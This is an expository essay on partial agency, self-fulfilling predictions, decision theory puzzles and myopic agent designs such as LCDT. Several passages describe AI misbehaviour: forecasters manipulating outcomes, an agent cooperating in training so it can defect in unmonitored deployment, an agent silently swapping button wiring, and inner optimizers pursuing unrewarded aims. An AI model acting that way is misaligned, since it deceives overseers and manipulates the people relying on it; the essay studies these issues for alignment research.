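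*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the more predictable treatment, since that makes the task equally easy for everyone. For example, the doctor might go by the most favourable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster gives the first treatment 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the doctor picks that treatment, and the liar's expected squared error is 0.09 higher than the honest forecaster's. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and gets accurate forecasts about it. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

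A designer can instead keep the effects of forecasts out of training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it releases a forecast counts for or against it in that training run. It can still answer questions about its influence, such as how likely a shortage would be if it announced 0.8. A separate program uses these answers to look for a forecast that would stay correct once released. For the petrol shortage, it would find 0.6. For the bank, it would find three candidates and choose among them by criteria that people can inspect, such as which is safest. If no forecast would stay correct, it can release one that comes close.

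This predictor would model its effect on the world without trying to use that effect to improve its accuracy. An agent can therefore know about a channel without optimizing through it. The proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove results under stated requirements for the training process, but they don't supply a complete algorithm.

### Deciding to believe

The petrol forecaster could announce a probability of 1 while privately believing 0.8. The forecaster couldn't separate the two this way if the belief itself changed the odds. Hilary Greaves collected cases where beliefs have this effect in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), where she asks what would follow if agents chose their beliefs for accuracy, as they choose acts for their results.

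In one case, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so whatever he believes is accurate. His expected squared error is zero whether he is certain of success or of failure, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the belief that would save his life. In another case, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she doubts that she will get the promotion. If her confidence is x, her chance is 1 − x, so only a confidence of 0.5 is accurate.

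In a third case, an agent does better by holding a plainly false belief. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5, and her total expected squared error is at least 2.5. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, her error about that child is 1, but all ten others come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total error is also 1. The false belief gives a lower error whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

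Most people would say that Emily should believe what she sees. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory for beliefs handles most of her puzzles well, but that no theory she considered gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's. She took this as evidence that ordinary standards of rational belief don't amount to maximizing accuracy. Those standards require each belief to follow the evidence for it and forbid giving up one true belief to gain ten others. They therefore require partiality, at least in an agent that values accuracy for its own sake.

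It's also unclear whether Emily could adopt the false belief if she wanted to. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something simply by choosing to. To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will would know they could do so regardless of the truth. If they remembered producing a state of mind this way, they could not regard it as a belief about how things are.

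Williams allowed that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. He imagined a father who wants to believe that his dead son is alive and might use hypnosis or drugs to do so. But the father has many other beliefs that suggest his son is dead, and he would have to get rid of those too. Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 with an imaginary community whose members can choose a belief and then immediately forget that they chose it. Nothing in their later thinking undermines the belief, so Williams's argument depends on people remembering that they chose what to believe.

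Software could do what Bennett imagined, since a program can write a number into the place where it stores a probability and delete the record. Suppose an agent's belief p, rather than its announcement, makes an event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p. If the agent sets p to 1 and remembers the formula, it can calculate that the probability is 0.8, which gives it a reason to revise its belief. It can keep the optimal belief of 1 only by forgetting the formula or not applying it. A belief of 0.6 is stable because the formula then gives a probability of 0.6. Bob's certainty that he will clear the chasm would also be stable, even if he remembered choosing it, because holding the belief makes it true. Williams's argument is therefore much weaker for self-fulfilling beliefs than for false ones.

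Gregory Kavka found a similar limit on intentions in "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before you would drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a bet that you would lose by not drinking.

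The prize gives you an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, because by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you foresee that you therefore won't drink it, you can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

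In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent gets a million dollars if it intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not it then drinks. The toxin would make it ill for a day, which is worth enduring for the million. But an agent that decides afresh each afternoon can't form the intention, because it knows that by then it will have no reason to drink. A machine that can edit its own policy could get the money by installing a rule tonight that makes it drink tomorrow, which Kavka's rules prevent a person from doing.

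### Whether accuracy is an end or a means

Shah objected that accurate beliefs are only a means to an end. Demski replied with the stronger claim that even an idealized full agent needs parts that fit beliefs to the world and never fit the world to beliefs. If he is right, full agency depends on partial agency within the agent.

For example, suppose a garage owner wants to make money and can buy insurance for $90 that pays $100 if there is a petrol shortage. The part of the owner's mind that makes forecasts only minimizes their squared error, and the forecasts influence drivers as before. It forecasts that a shortage is certain, so the owner buys the insurance. The actual probability is 0.8, so the insurance pays $80 on average and the owner loses an average of $10. The owner needs a forecast that gives the actual probability, including the effect of the forecast itself.

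Shah's view explains other cases better. Suppose Bob's chance of clearing the chasm is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is his confidence that he will clear it. The only accurate confidence is 0.6, which gives him a 60% chance. If he could make himself certain, his chance would rise to 80%, although his belief would be inaccurate. If Bob values only reaching the other side, and the inaccurate belief won't mislead him about anything else, he should prefer it. He has a reason to be accurate only to the extent that accuracy helps him achieve what he values.

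The definition of a channel helps separate the two claims. Bob doesn't value accuracy for itself, so making the world match his beliefs isn't one of his channels, and ignoring it doesn't make him partial. The effect of his confidence on the jump is a channel, so he is partial if he ignores it. For a forecasting part whose only aim is low error, changing the event it forecasts is a channel too. Demski is right that such a part must be partial to serve the garage owner well, and Shah is right that the reason is what the owner wants.

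An agent pursuing accuracy adjusts its beliefs in one direction only. Even granting that accuracy is a means to an end, Demski wasn't sure that "optimization" is the right word for this adjustment.

He also doubted his own claim. If a full agent is one that follows UDT, it never updates, so it may have no beliefs that need to fit the world. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of 0.4 to a cloudy morning followed by rain and 0.1 to a cloudy morning followed by a dry day. An agent that updates when it sees clouds assigns rain an 80% chance and takes an umbrella. An agent following UDT instead compares policies. Taking an umbrella on cloudy mornings is useful with probability 0.4 and pointless with probability 0.1. These are the same four-to-one odds, so it also takes the umbrella, but it never revises a probability.

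Demski therefore weakened his claim to say that fuller agents often want less full optimization in some of their parts. An embedded agent also has to revise its beliefs because it can't work out every consequence of its prior in advance. Its estimates have to change as its calculations finish, even if it observes nothing new. Demski notes in the original post that nobody knows how to make an agent fully updateless about facts of logic and mathematics.

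## Effects through observers who predict the agent

In the toxin puzzle, a scanner detects an intention to drink the toxin, and the billionaire pays for that intention before anyone drinks. Other observers can also respond to a computation. They may read a program's code, run a copy of it, or guess what it will do from how it and similar programs have behaved. If an observer's response affects something the agent values, then the agent's computation affects it through the observer, even if the agent has not acted yet or never does.

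Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a case in which a program can affect what happens without acting. A designer wants a program that plants flowers but gives it goals that have nothing to do with flowers. The designer then examines the code and runs the program only if it will predictably plant them. Planting flowers sets back the program's own goals, but never existing would set them back more. A program that would refuse to plant is never run, so its disposition to refuse harms its goals even though it never acts.

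### Seeing the money first

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following CDT takes both boxes, and an agent following EDT or UDT takes only the opaque one. EDT and UDT disagree if both boxes are transparent and the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large one, where the predictor puts the money only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 in the small box.

Under CDT the agent takes both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Under EDT it also takes both, because it already knows what the large box contains and its choice gives it no further evidence about that. Under UDT the agent leaves the $1,000, because it compares policies from before it looked. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent that leaves the $1,000 only when the large box is full averages $990,010, while one that always takes everything averages $11,000.

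An agent following EDT would do better if it couldn't look inside the boxes. A predictor that knows the agent will look expects it to take both boxes. If the agent can't look, it takes one box and averages $990,000.

Schwarz thinks that taking both transparent boxes is rational, although almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1,000,000 and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose functional decision theory resembles UDT, argue that taking one box is rational because we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Both sides agree about the winnings, but they disagree about whether a theory of rationality should evaluate the act, given what the agent can see, or the way of deciding that the predictor examined. The channel through the predictor exists whoever is right, but if Schwarz is right, it is sometimes rational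 to be a partial agent.

In another case from Demski's post, EDT gives a different answer from both of the other theories. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster has done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A predictor knows whether the disaster has happened and how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if the disaster has happened or the agent would pay, but not both. An agent following EDT that receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is undamaged. But paying has no effect on whether the house was damaged. Counting the damage, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

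| Situation | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque large box | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Transparent boxes, large box full | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| Letter demanding $1,000 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) counts an observer's response only if its act will cause that response, as when a rival watches a firm's factory and reacts. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) counts anything its act still gives evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore stops counting the prediction once it has looked in the box, and in XOR blackmail it wastes money by paying the sender of the letter. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) counts every response to its policy, including responses to what it would do in situations that never arise.

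### An agent that can predict its predictor

An agent can also learn what is in an opaque box by calculating. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate the predictor to work out its prediction. The predictor can't fully simulate the agent, but it can still draw conclusions about the agent by general reasoning. Gary Drescher described the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev modeled it formally.

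*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by a writer using the name orthonormal, sets out a version in which both parties search for proofs. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and can search for as long as it likes. The predictor uses the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger, but can only consider proofs up to a certain length. The agent looks first for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, and it takes the first act for which it finds a proof. The argument runs as follows:

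1. Suppose that the predictor fills the box. The agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's whole computation. It then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. Suppose that the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can prove this too. The most it can prove that any act yields is $1,000, for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can prove that steps 1 and 2 are correct without carrying out the agent's search. It therefore predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the large one empty.

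The agent gets $1,000, but if the two parties swap proof systems and search limits, it gets $1,000,000. After the swap, the agent can no longer trace the predictor's search to the end, but its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent therefore takes one box, and the predictor foresees this.

One commenter pointed out that the losing agent cannot prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing and finds no proof that it would yield $1,000,000.

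An agent affects what others predict about it through what it will find out before it chooses and how it will respond to what it finds. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can get $1,000,000 if it declines to compute the prediction and predictably takes one box, or if it computes the prediction but takes one box whatever the answer is. It loses out if it lets the answer decide its choice.

An agent can affect the box's contents through the predictor only if the predictor would have filled the box for an agent that decided differently. A program that leaves the box empty for everyone will be right about every agent that takes both boxes, but no agent can gain by taking only one. An agent that works out what such a program does should take the $1,000.

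### How early to choose a policy

Demski's 2017 post proposes that the agent choose a policy before it has thought for long. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It runs the inductor briefly and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent uses the results.

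When the agent chooses its policy, it can't yet tell whether the large box is full, but it can expect the predictor to foresee the policy. It therefore commits to taking one box, and does so even after further calculation reveals what the large box contains. The predictor only has to reproduce the brief calculation that selected the policy, so it doesn't need the agent's full computing power.

An agent of this kind can also exploit a predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only one box, the agent can take one box 95.1% of the time and average $1,000,049. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent does best by always taking one box.

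The method fails if the agent already knows too much when it chooses a policy. In counterfactual mugging, the earlier coin-toss example, a predictor asks for $100 on heads and, on tails, rewards agents that would have paid on heads. The coin can be replaced with a distant digit of π, where an even digit counts as heads. An agent that can't yet calculate the digit commits to paying, but one that can calculate it before choosing a policy refuses if the digit is even, because it knows that paying would only lose it $100.

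The designer can make the agent choose earlier, but then a digit that is easier to compute will cause the same failure. For any fixed schedule, some problem depends on a fact the agent already knows when it selects its policy, so the agent isn't updateless enough with respect to that fact. The program that plants flowers may face the same difficulty. If it knows from its axioms or senses that it exists, and knows this before choosing a policy, it sees no reason to plant anything, and the designer never runs it.

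Choosing very early is also risky, because an inductor that has barely run has poor beliefs and may select a senseless policy. Demski called his method a dirty trick and offered no principled way to set the time. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on the post that an even earlier stage of the inductor could decide how to use the stage that selects the policy. That is also a fixed schedule, so it too would fail if the digit were easy enough. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. An agent could hand control to beings that people don't think exist if it disregards too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it disregards too little.

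Early commitment also helps less when the observer commits early too, as in the earlier market when both firms settle on 6 units.

### Whether the agent might be the prediction

An agent following CDT may be able to recover the lost money without changing how it evaluates acts. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the copy also seems to see two boxes in front of it, so the agent can't be sure it isn't the copy. If it is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and CDT requires it to count that effect.

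Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the copy or the real agent. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more if it is the copy and $1,000 less if it is real. Taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more on average, so the agent takes one box. It would also take one box at any other probability of being the copy above 1 in 1,001. The argument assumes that the copy cares about how much money the real agent receives. A copy that cared only about its own future inside the simulation would have no reason to leave the $1,000.

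The argument also applies when the boxes are transparent, because an agent that sees $1,000,000 may be a simulation that the predictor is showing a full box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the agent's probability of being a simulation at 2/3 if the predictor runs two simulations.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this argument extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the policy with the best expected result before the problem starts, counting everything that depends on the agent's policy. They first consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which could reach that accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy takes only that box.

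Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent is to be the copy in cases like this. On one view, called halfing, finding oneself in front of the boxes is no evidence about the coin, because the real agent faces them whether the coin lands heads or tails. Tails keeps its probability of 1/2, and the agent is the copy with probability 1/4. On another view, called thirding, the agent reasons from the expected number of agents in its position. There is always one real agent, and half the time there is also a copy, so the expected number is 1.5. The copy accounts for 0.5 of this, so the agent is the copy with probability 1/3.

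With $1,000 in the small box, an agent following CDT takes one box under both thirding and halfing. The two differ if the small box holds $400,000. Judged in advance, taking one box is then worth $750,000 and taking both $650,000. With thirding, the gain from taking one box is (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $400,000, or about $66,667, so the agent takes one. With halfing, it is (1/4) × $1,000,000 − (3/4) × $400,000 = −$50,000, so the agent takes both. Thirding gives the right answer because its gain is exactly the $100,000 difference judged in advance, divided by the expected number of agents, 1.5.

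Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT with thirding always permits the best policy if everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and other parties that respond to the agent in more complicated ways. Let p be the probability that the agent takes some act, and F(p) the probability that the other party responds in a certain way. If F is a suitable polynomial, the other party behaves exactly as though it ran a fixed number of copies of the agent and acted on what they did. If F is only continuous, models with more and more copies can approximate it. If F is also differentiable (its graph has a slope at every point), the agent can use a model that is accurate for small changes in its policy. Cooper and colleagues also define beliefs that weight each party by how it responds to such changes, without using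 simulations.

In that last form, an agent may have to treat itself as possibly being a prediction even if the predictor only examined its genes and never ran a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably identify with anything that behaves as it does. Someone who rejects this can still use the probabilities to make good choices, but not to describe where the agent might be.

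### Where the simulation argument fails

The theorems show that an agent following CDT could settle on the best policy, but not that it will. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice and forgets her first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as though she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being one of the simulations. She then has no reason to change her probability of cooperating if it is 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Her expected payoffs at these probabilities are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. The third is the best policy available, and the second is the worst.

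The argument can also fail if the predictor's response jumps, as when the predictor fills the large box only if the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box. The best policy is then to take one box exactly 95% of the time, whether the small box holds $1,000 or $2,000. But an agent following CDT randomizes only if both acts look equally good to it, so the probability it gives to being the prediction has to balance the money in the small box, and a probability that balances $1,000 doesn't balance $2,000. Cooper and colleagues require that an agent's beliefs about where it is not depend on how much money is at stake, so no such beliefs can work in both cases. They also prove the stronger result that a single problem with a jump can defeat every theory of this kind that gives some probability to being an exact copy that may exist and none to being in a situation that never occurs.

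The agent and its copies must also be able to randomize independently. Suppose the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. If the agent and its copy toss separate coins, taking a random box earns $0.50 on average. If their random choices always match, taking a box always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent following CDT can't settle on that policy. If it expected its copy to take neither box, it would expect to gain $0.50 by taking one, since each box would have a half chance of holding the $3. If a program draws its random numbers from a fixed seed and the predictor has the seed, the copy's random choices will match the program's.

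### A design that ignores other agents

Some designers would rather remove the observer channel than have an agent exploit it. An agent that takes its overseer's reactions into account may behave well only while it is being watched. To prevent this, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes "lonely" CDT, a variant of CDT in which the agent assumes that its acts can't influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones.

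LCDT works on a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each choice or event to whatever it influences. Before choosing, the agent cuts the last arrow in every path from its present decision to another decision. To predict the decisions it has cut off, it averages over a fixed guess about what it will do now. The agent makes these cuts only when it chooses, so it can still learn an accurate model in which its acts influence people.

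One of their problems has a training stage, where an overseer checks the agent, and a deployment stage, where nobody does. The agent can cooperate or defect but can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Cooperating in training earns nothing and takes the agent on to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. The diagram has two paths:

training: choice → overseer → reward

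deployment: choice → reward

An agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at about 1.56 when p = 5/8. Shimi and Hubinger mention 1/3, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs. An agent following CDT with thirding would also settle on 5/8. It would sometimes cooperate in training because that is how it gets the larger reward.

Under LCDT, the agent cuts the arrow from its choice to the overseer. The training stage then has some expected value r that doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the agent considers both stages equally likely, defecting is worth 0.5r + 0.5 × 4 = 0.5r + 2 and cooperating is worth 0.5r, so it always defects. It earns only 1, because the overseer catches it in training. Shimi and Hubinger want this result, since designers can correct a fault they can see. Under a weaker cut that lets the agent count effects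 passing through one other decision, it no longer always defects in training.

Shimi and Hubinger accept that an agent following LCDT couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to change nothing. The agent also has to recognize which parts of its model are agents. If it represented a person as a mass of cells, none of which is an agent, it could manipulate the person freely. Shimi and Hubinger expect the design to be useful mainly for simulating something else, such as HCH, a hypothetical setup where a person answers questions by consulting simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. To imitate HCH, the agent only has to output what HCH would, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

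### Objections to LCDT

One commenter argued that LCDT either prevents planning or still allows it, depending on the agent's fixed guess about its own later actions. If the agent guesses that it will do nothing after the present moment, it never starts a task that takes several steps, including thinking a problem through. If it guesses that it will go on choosing much as it does now, it can take the first step of a long plan and count on its later self to take the next. Shimi agreed and did not know where the guess should come from. He granted that this is a drawback if people want the agent to solve problems directly, but he thought the agent could still reason at length when simulating another system.

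Joe Collman raised a different difficulty, using the example of an agent that considers burning a kite while a person is flying it. The person could move the kite left, move it right, or wave their arms angrily, but once the kite has burned, only the last option remains. The agent must still assume that burning the kite has no effect on what the person decides. It therefore either concludes that burning the kite does nothing, or models a burned kite that somebody is probably still flying. Nearly every act changes somebody's options a little, so Collman doubted that the agent could predict much.

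Hubinger accepted the incoherence but replied that it arises only when the agent chooses, so it doesn't damage what the agent learns. He also said that simulating HCH doesn't require changing anybody's options. Another commenter said that a causal model with cut arrows always produces some score for an act. In this case the model might describe a person miming the movements of flying a kite. But the score may be nonsense, and the agent would act on it.

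Collman then pointed out that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to people's plans for a slight gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later self will decide as before. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, a weaker goal than producing one that does what people want. Hubinger added that if the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where designers can correct it.

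This reply depends on the designers noticing the fault. Collman gave an example in which a person chooses between two buttons and the agent swaps the wires behind them. The agent has changed the result of the choice without influencing the choice itself. Shimi thought an agent would have no reason to hide the swap. Collman agreed but noted that it would have no reason to reveal it either.

He also questioned the use that Shimi and Hubinger had in mind, because a detailed simulation of HCH may contain parts that count as agents. If it does, the agent would ignore how its adjustments affect those parts, and would adjust the simulation badly. Hubinger called this a real concern. He suggested that it might be safer if the agent had to simulate people without creating any agents, but that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

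An agent's uncertainty about whether it is a simulation can also restore influence that LCDT was meant to remove. A commenter on Shimi and Hubinger's post, crediting James Lucassen, imagined someone who runs 1,000 copies of the agent and rewards each copy for a particular act. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it is almost certain that it is a copy, and it performs the act to get the reward. Cutting arrows to other agents doesn't prevent this, because a simple program that isn't an agent can check the act and issue the reward.

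## Whether any learning process rewards full agency

Shimi and Hubinger had to cut arrows out of their agent's causal diagram to make the agent ignore its overseer. Demski suspected that ordinary learning leaves channels out without this intervention, because of how it assigns credit for results. If every learning process does this, no agent can reach full agency by learning, even if full agents are possible.

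### Decisions that disagree with each other

Soon after *Partial Agency*, Demski tried to describe short-sighted agents more exactly by allowing an agent to have a different goal for each decision. For a series of decisions and rewards, the agent's generalized objective assigns a weight fₙ(i) to each pair, which is how much reward i counts in making decision n. If fₙ(n) is 1 and all the other weights are 0, the agent makes each decision only for the reward that comes with it, which Demski calls absolute myopia. If the weights depend on i alone, all the decisions serve the same goal and the agent is consistent over time. Demski calls any other objective myopic.

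Exponential discounting counts as consistent, although its usual formula, fₙ(i) = cⁱ⁻ⁿ with c below 1, depends on n. Multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank, and multiplying them by cⁿ gives cⁱ, which depends only on i.

Now suppose an agent gives the present reward a weight of 1 and every later reward a weight of 1/2. In each of ten rounds, it can give up 1 unit of reward to receive 1.5 units in the next round. In round 1, it wants to make this trade in round 5, since the loss and the gain both have a weight of 1/2 and the gain is larger. But in round 5 the loss counts in full and the gain is worth only 0.75, so it refuses. It refuses in every other round for the same reason.

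If the agent paid every time, it would lose 1 in round 1 and gain 0.5 in each of the other nine rounds. By the first decision's weights, this plan is worth −1 + 9 × 0.25 = 1.25, and it is also a gain by the weights of every later decision. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Paying every time is a Pareto improvement with the agent's ten decisions in place of people, but the agent doesn't do it. Demski therefore also defines myopia as failing to take certain Pareto improvements. An agent that took all of them would behave as though it had a single set of weights for all its decisions.

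The Pareto definition covers more cases than the generalized objective. The petrol forecaster gained on the same forecast it distorted, so even an absolutely myopic objective allows the manipulation. A forecaster that ignores this opportunity is partial in a way the weights can't express. Demski found the Pareto definition unsatisfying, though, because it describes what an agent fails to do but not what it is trying to do.

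Newcomb's problem shows why consistent discounting isn't enough for full agency. Suppose an agent meets the predictor repeatedly, and taking both boxes once makes the predictor leave the large box empty next time. The agent gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 at the next meeting. If it discounts by 10% a day and the meetings are more than 65 days apart, that loss is worth less than $1,000 today, so it takes both boxes. Yet it would prefer to take one box at all future meetings, and would bind itself to do so if it could, so its choices are inconsistent even though its discounting is consistent.

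Demski conjectured that no learning system can be set up to eventually learn to take all the Pareto improvements. He reasoned by analogy with mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules that give people the right incentives. The hypotheses inside a learner compete somewhat as people do, and the training procedure sets the rules of the competition. Many theorems in mechanism design show that no set of rules achieves everything the designer wants, so he expected something similar for learning.

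He called the conjecture vague because he had not defined what it means to learn to take every improvement. He also gave a reason to doubt it. An agent whose decisions are inconsistent can often gain by modifying itself to be more consistent. If many partial agents would move towards full agency in this way, a training process might only have to bring an agent close enough for this self-modification to begin.

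### Free riders among hypotheses

The conjecture grew out of an argument about prediction. Suppose a system makes a prediction every day, people read it, and certain predictions make people behave more regularly the next day. The system takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. A hypothesis's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability, so a difference of 0.1 in log loss changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1.

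Suppose one hypothesis distorts its predictions to make the next day easier to predict, which adds 0.1 to its log loss every day. Another hypothesis predicts just as well but without the distortion. Both benefit equally when people behave more regularly, so however large that benefit is, only the extra 0.1 changes the odds between them. After 50 days, the odds have moved against the first hypothesis by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Eventually it has too little weight to influence the average prediction, so people stop behaving more regularly and every hypothesis has a higher loss than before.

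In *Partial Agency*, Demski says a hypothesis is like a parasite if it benefits from another's manipulation without taking the losses. He makes the same argument about neural networks. When a network answers a question well, training strengthens the parts that produced the answer, but not the parts that made the question easier by influencing the data beforehand. If the same parts did both, manipulation can persist. But other parts that can give the easy answer share the credit, so the manipulating parts may not get enough to make up for their earlier losses.

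Accurate hypotheses gain weight in the petrol example too, so a forecaster that averages hypotheses ends up announcing 0.6. A forecaster that keeps adjusting to the last response does too.

The argument extends to Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. Solomonoff induction gives each program an initial weight based on its length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It doesn't assume that data are independent of earlier predictions, so it can consider hypotheses on which predictions affect later data. But it scores a program only by the probability the program gave to what happened, regardless of how much the program influenced the prediction people read. A program that changed the world gets no more credit than one that gave the same probability but had almost no weight at the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its acts, does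 track which act the system took, so it can credit that act for later rewards.

A commenter objected that programs closer to full agency might be simpler, so Solomonoff induction would give them more weight from the start. Demski replied that they would still lose in the long run, though they might be common in practice. If the free rider is 20 bits longer than the manipulator, it starts with about a millionth of the manipulator's weight, but a daily advantage of 0.1 closes the gap in 139 days.

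The free rider must predict the easier data as well as the manipulator does. Suppose instead that the manipulator makes people's behaviour follow a pattern that only it can recognize, which lowers its log loss by 0.3 a day. It then gains 0.2 a day on its rivals after subtracting the 0.1 it loses by manipulating. Demski expects something like this if training produces an inner optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself pursues a goal. Few other parts of the network would have the information needed to benefit from its plans, so it would receive most of the credit for them.

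Such a system might also have aims that training never rewarded. It could give short-sighted answers throughout training while valuing more distant outcomes. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. The free-rider argument is about what training rewards, and a trained system may still come to optimize through channels it received no credit for.

### Evolution in a shared world

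Evolutionary search seems to avoid the problem because it scores whole programs and doesn't divide credit among their parts. The commenter Ofer argued that it would tend to produce far-sighted models if it ran long enough, since a trait that helps in later rounds should be more likely to survive.

Ofer gave an example with two rounds. In the first, the correct answers are random, so no model can do better than chance. But a model's answers make the second round's questions more predictable if one of its parameters is large. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, wouldn't favor increasing the parameter, because the parameter doesn't improve the model's answers to the questions it is given in either round. Ofer thought an evolutionary algorithm would increase it, because models with a large value would do better in the second round.

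Demski asked why models with a large parameter would do better than the rest of the population. All the models face the same second round, so those with a small parameter benefit just as much. Ofer agreed that the example was wrong and withdrew the claim that evolutionary algorithms produce far-sighted models by default.

The reply depends on the models sharing a world. If each had its own copy, only the models with a large parameter would get the easier questions, and selection would favour them. Demski had already accepted that a search can find fully far-sighted behaviour if it can simulate the environment, restart it and compare complete runs. But such a search optimizes the environment from outside, like the algorithm Shah imagined running the whole universe. A robot that must learn while it works can't restart its surroundings to see what another program would have done.

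Demski also sees partial agency in natural evolution, which happens in a shared world. A gene spreads by doing better than its rivals, so it can gain as much by reducing other organisms' reproduction as by increasing its own. Selection can therefore favour genes that harm the whole population, in extreme cases driving it to extinction. He thinks the effect is usually mild, because a gene has few ways to harm organisms that don't carry it, and those organisms usually evolve defences.

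### Learning to predict and learning to act

Demski looked for a more general reason in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Credit assignment means using feedback to decide which parts of a strategy to change. This is easy for predictions. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, a higher number would have been better. The forecaster can work out the loss any other forecast would have had, provided the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

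Someone learning to act lacks this information. Suppose a shopkeeper changes suppliers in week 12 and profits rise in week 32. The rise may have come from the change or from something the shopkeeper did in week 25. Even if the change caused it, the shopkeeper doesn't know what profits another supplier would have brought, and so can't tell whether the choice was good.

Researchers met this difficulty in the 1970s, when John Holland built systems out of many small rules that paid each other. A rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules were parasites that earned money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Some researchers instead scored whole sets of rules together, which avoids dividing the credit but prevents the system from learning during the task.

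Current methods for learning to act rely on further assumptions. Many divide experience into episodes and assume that an act affects rewards only within its own episode. Policy-gradient methods can instead credit every reward to all the acts that came before it. This credits many acts with rewards they didn't cause, but the errors cancel out over time if the learner keeps returning to the same situations. Demski argues that in the real world, this could take longer than the universe will last.

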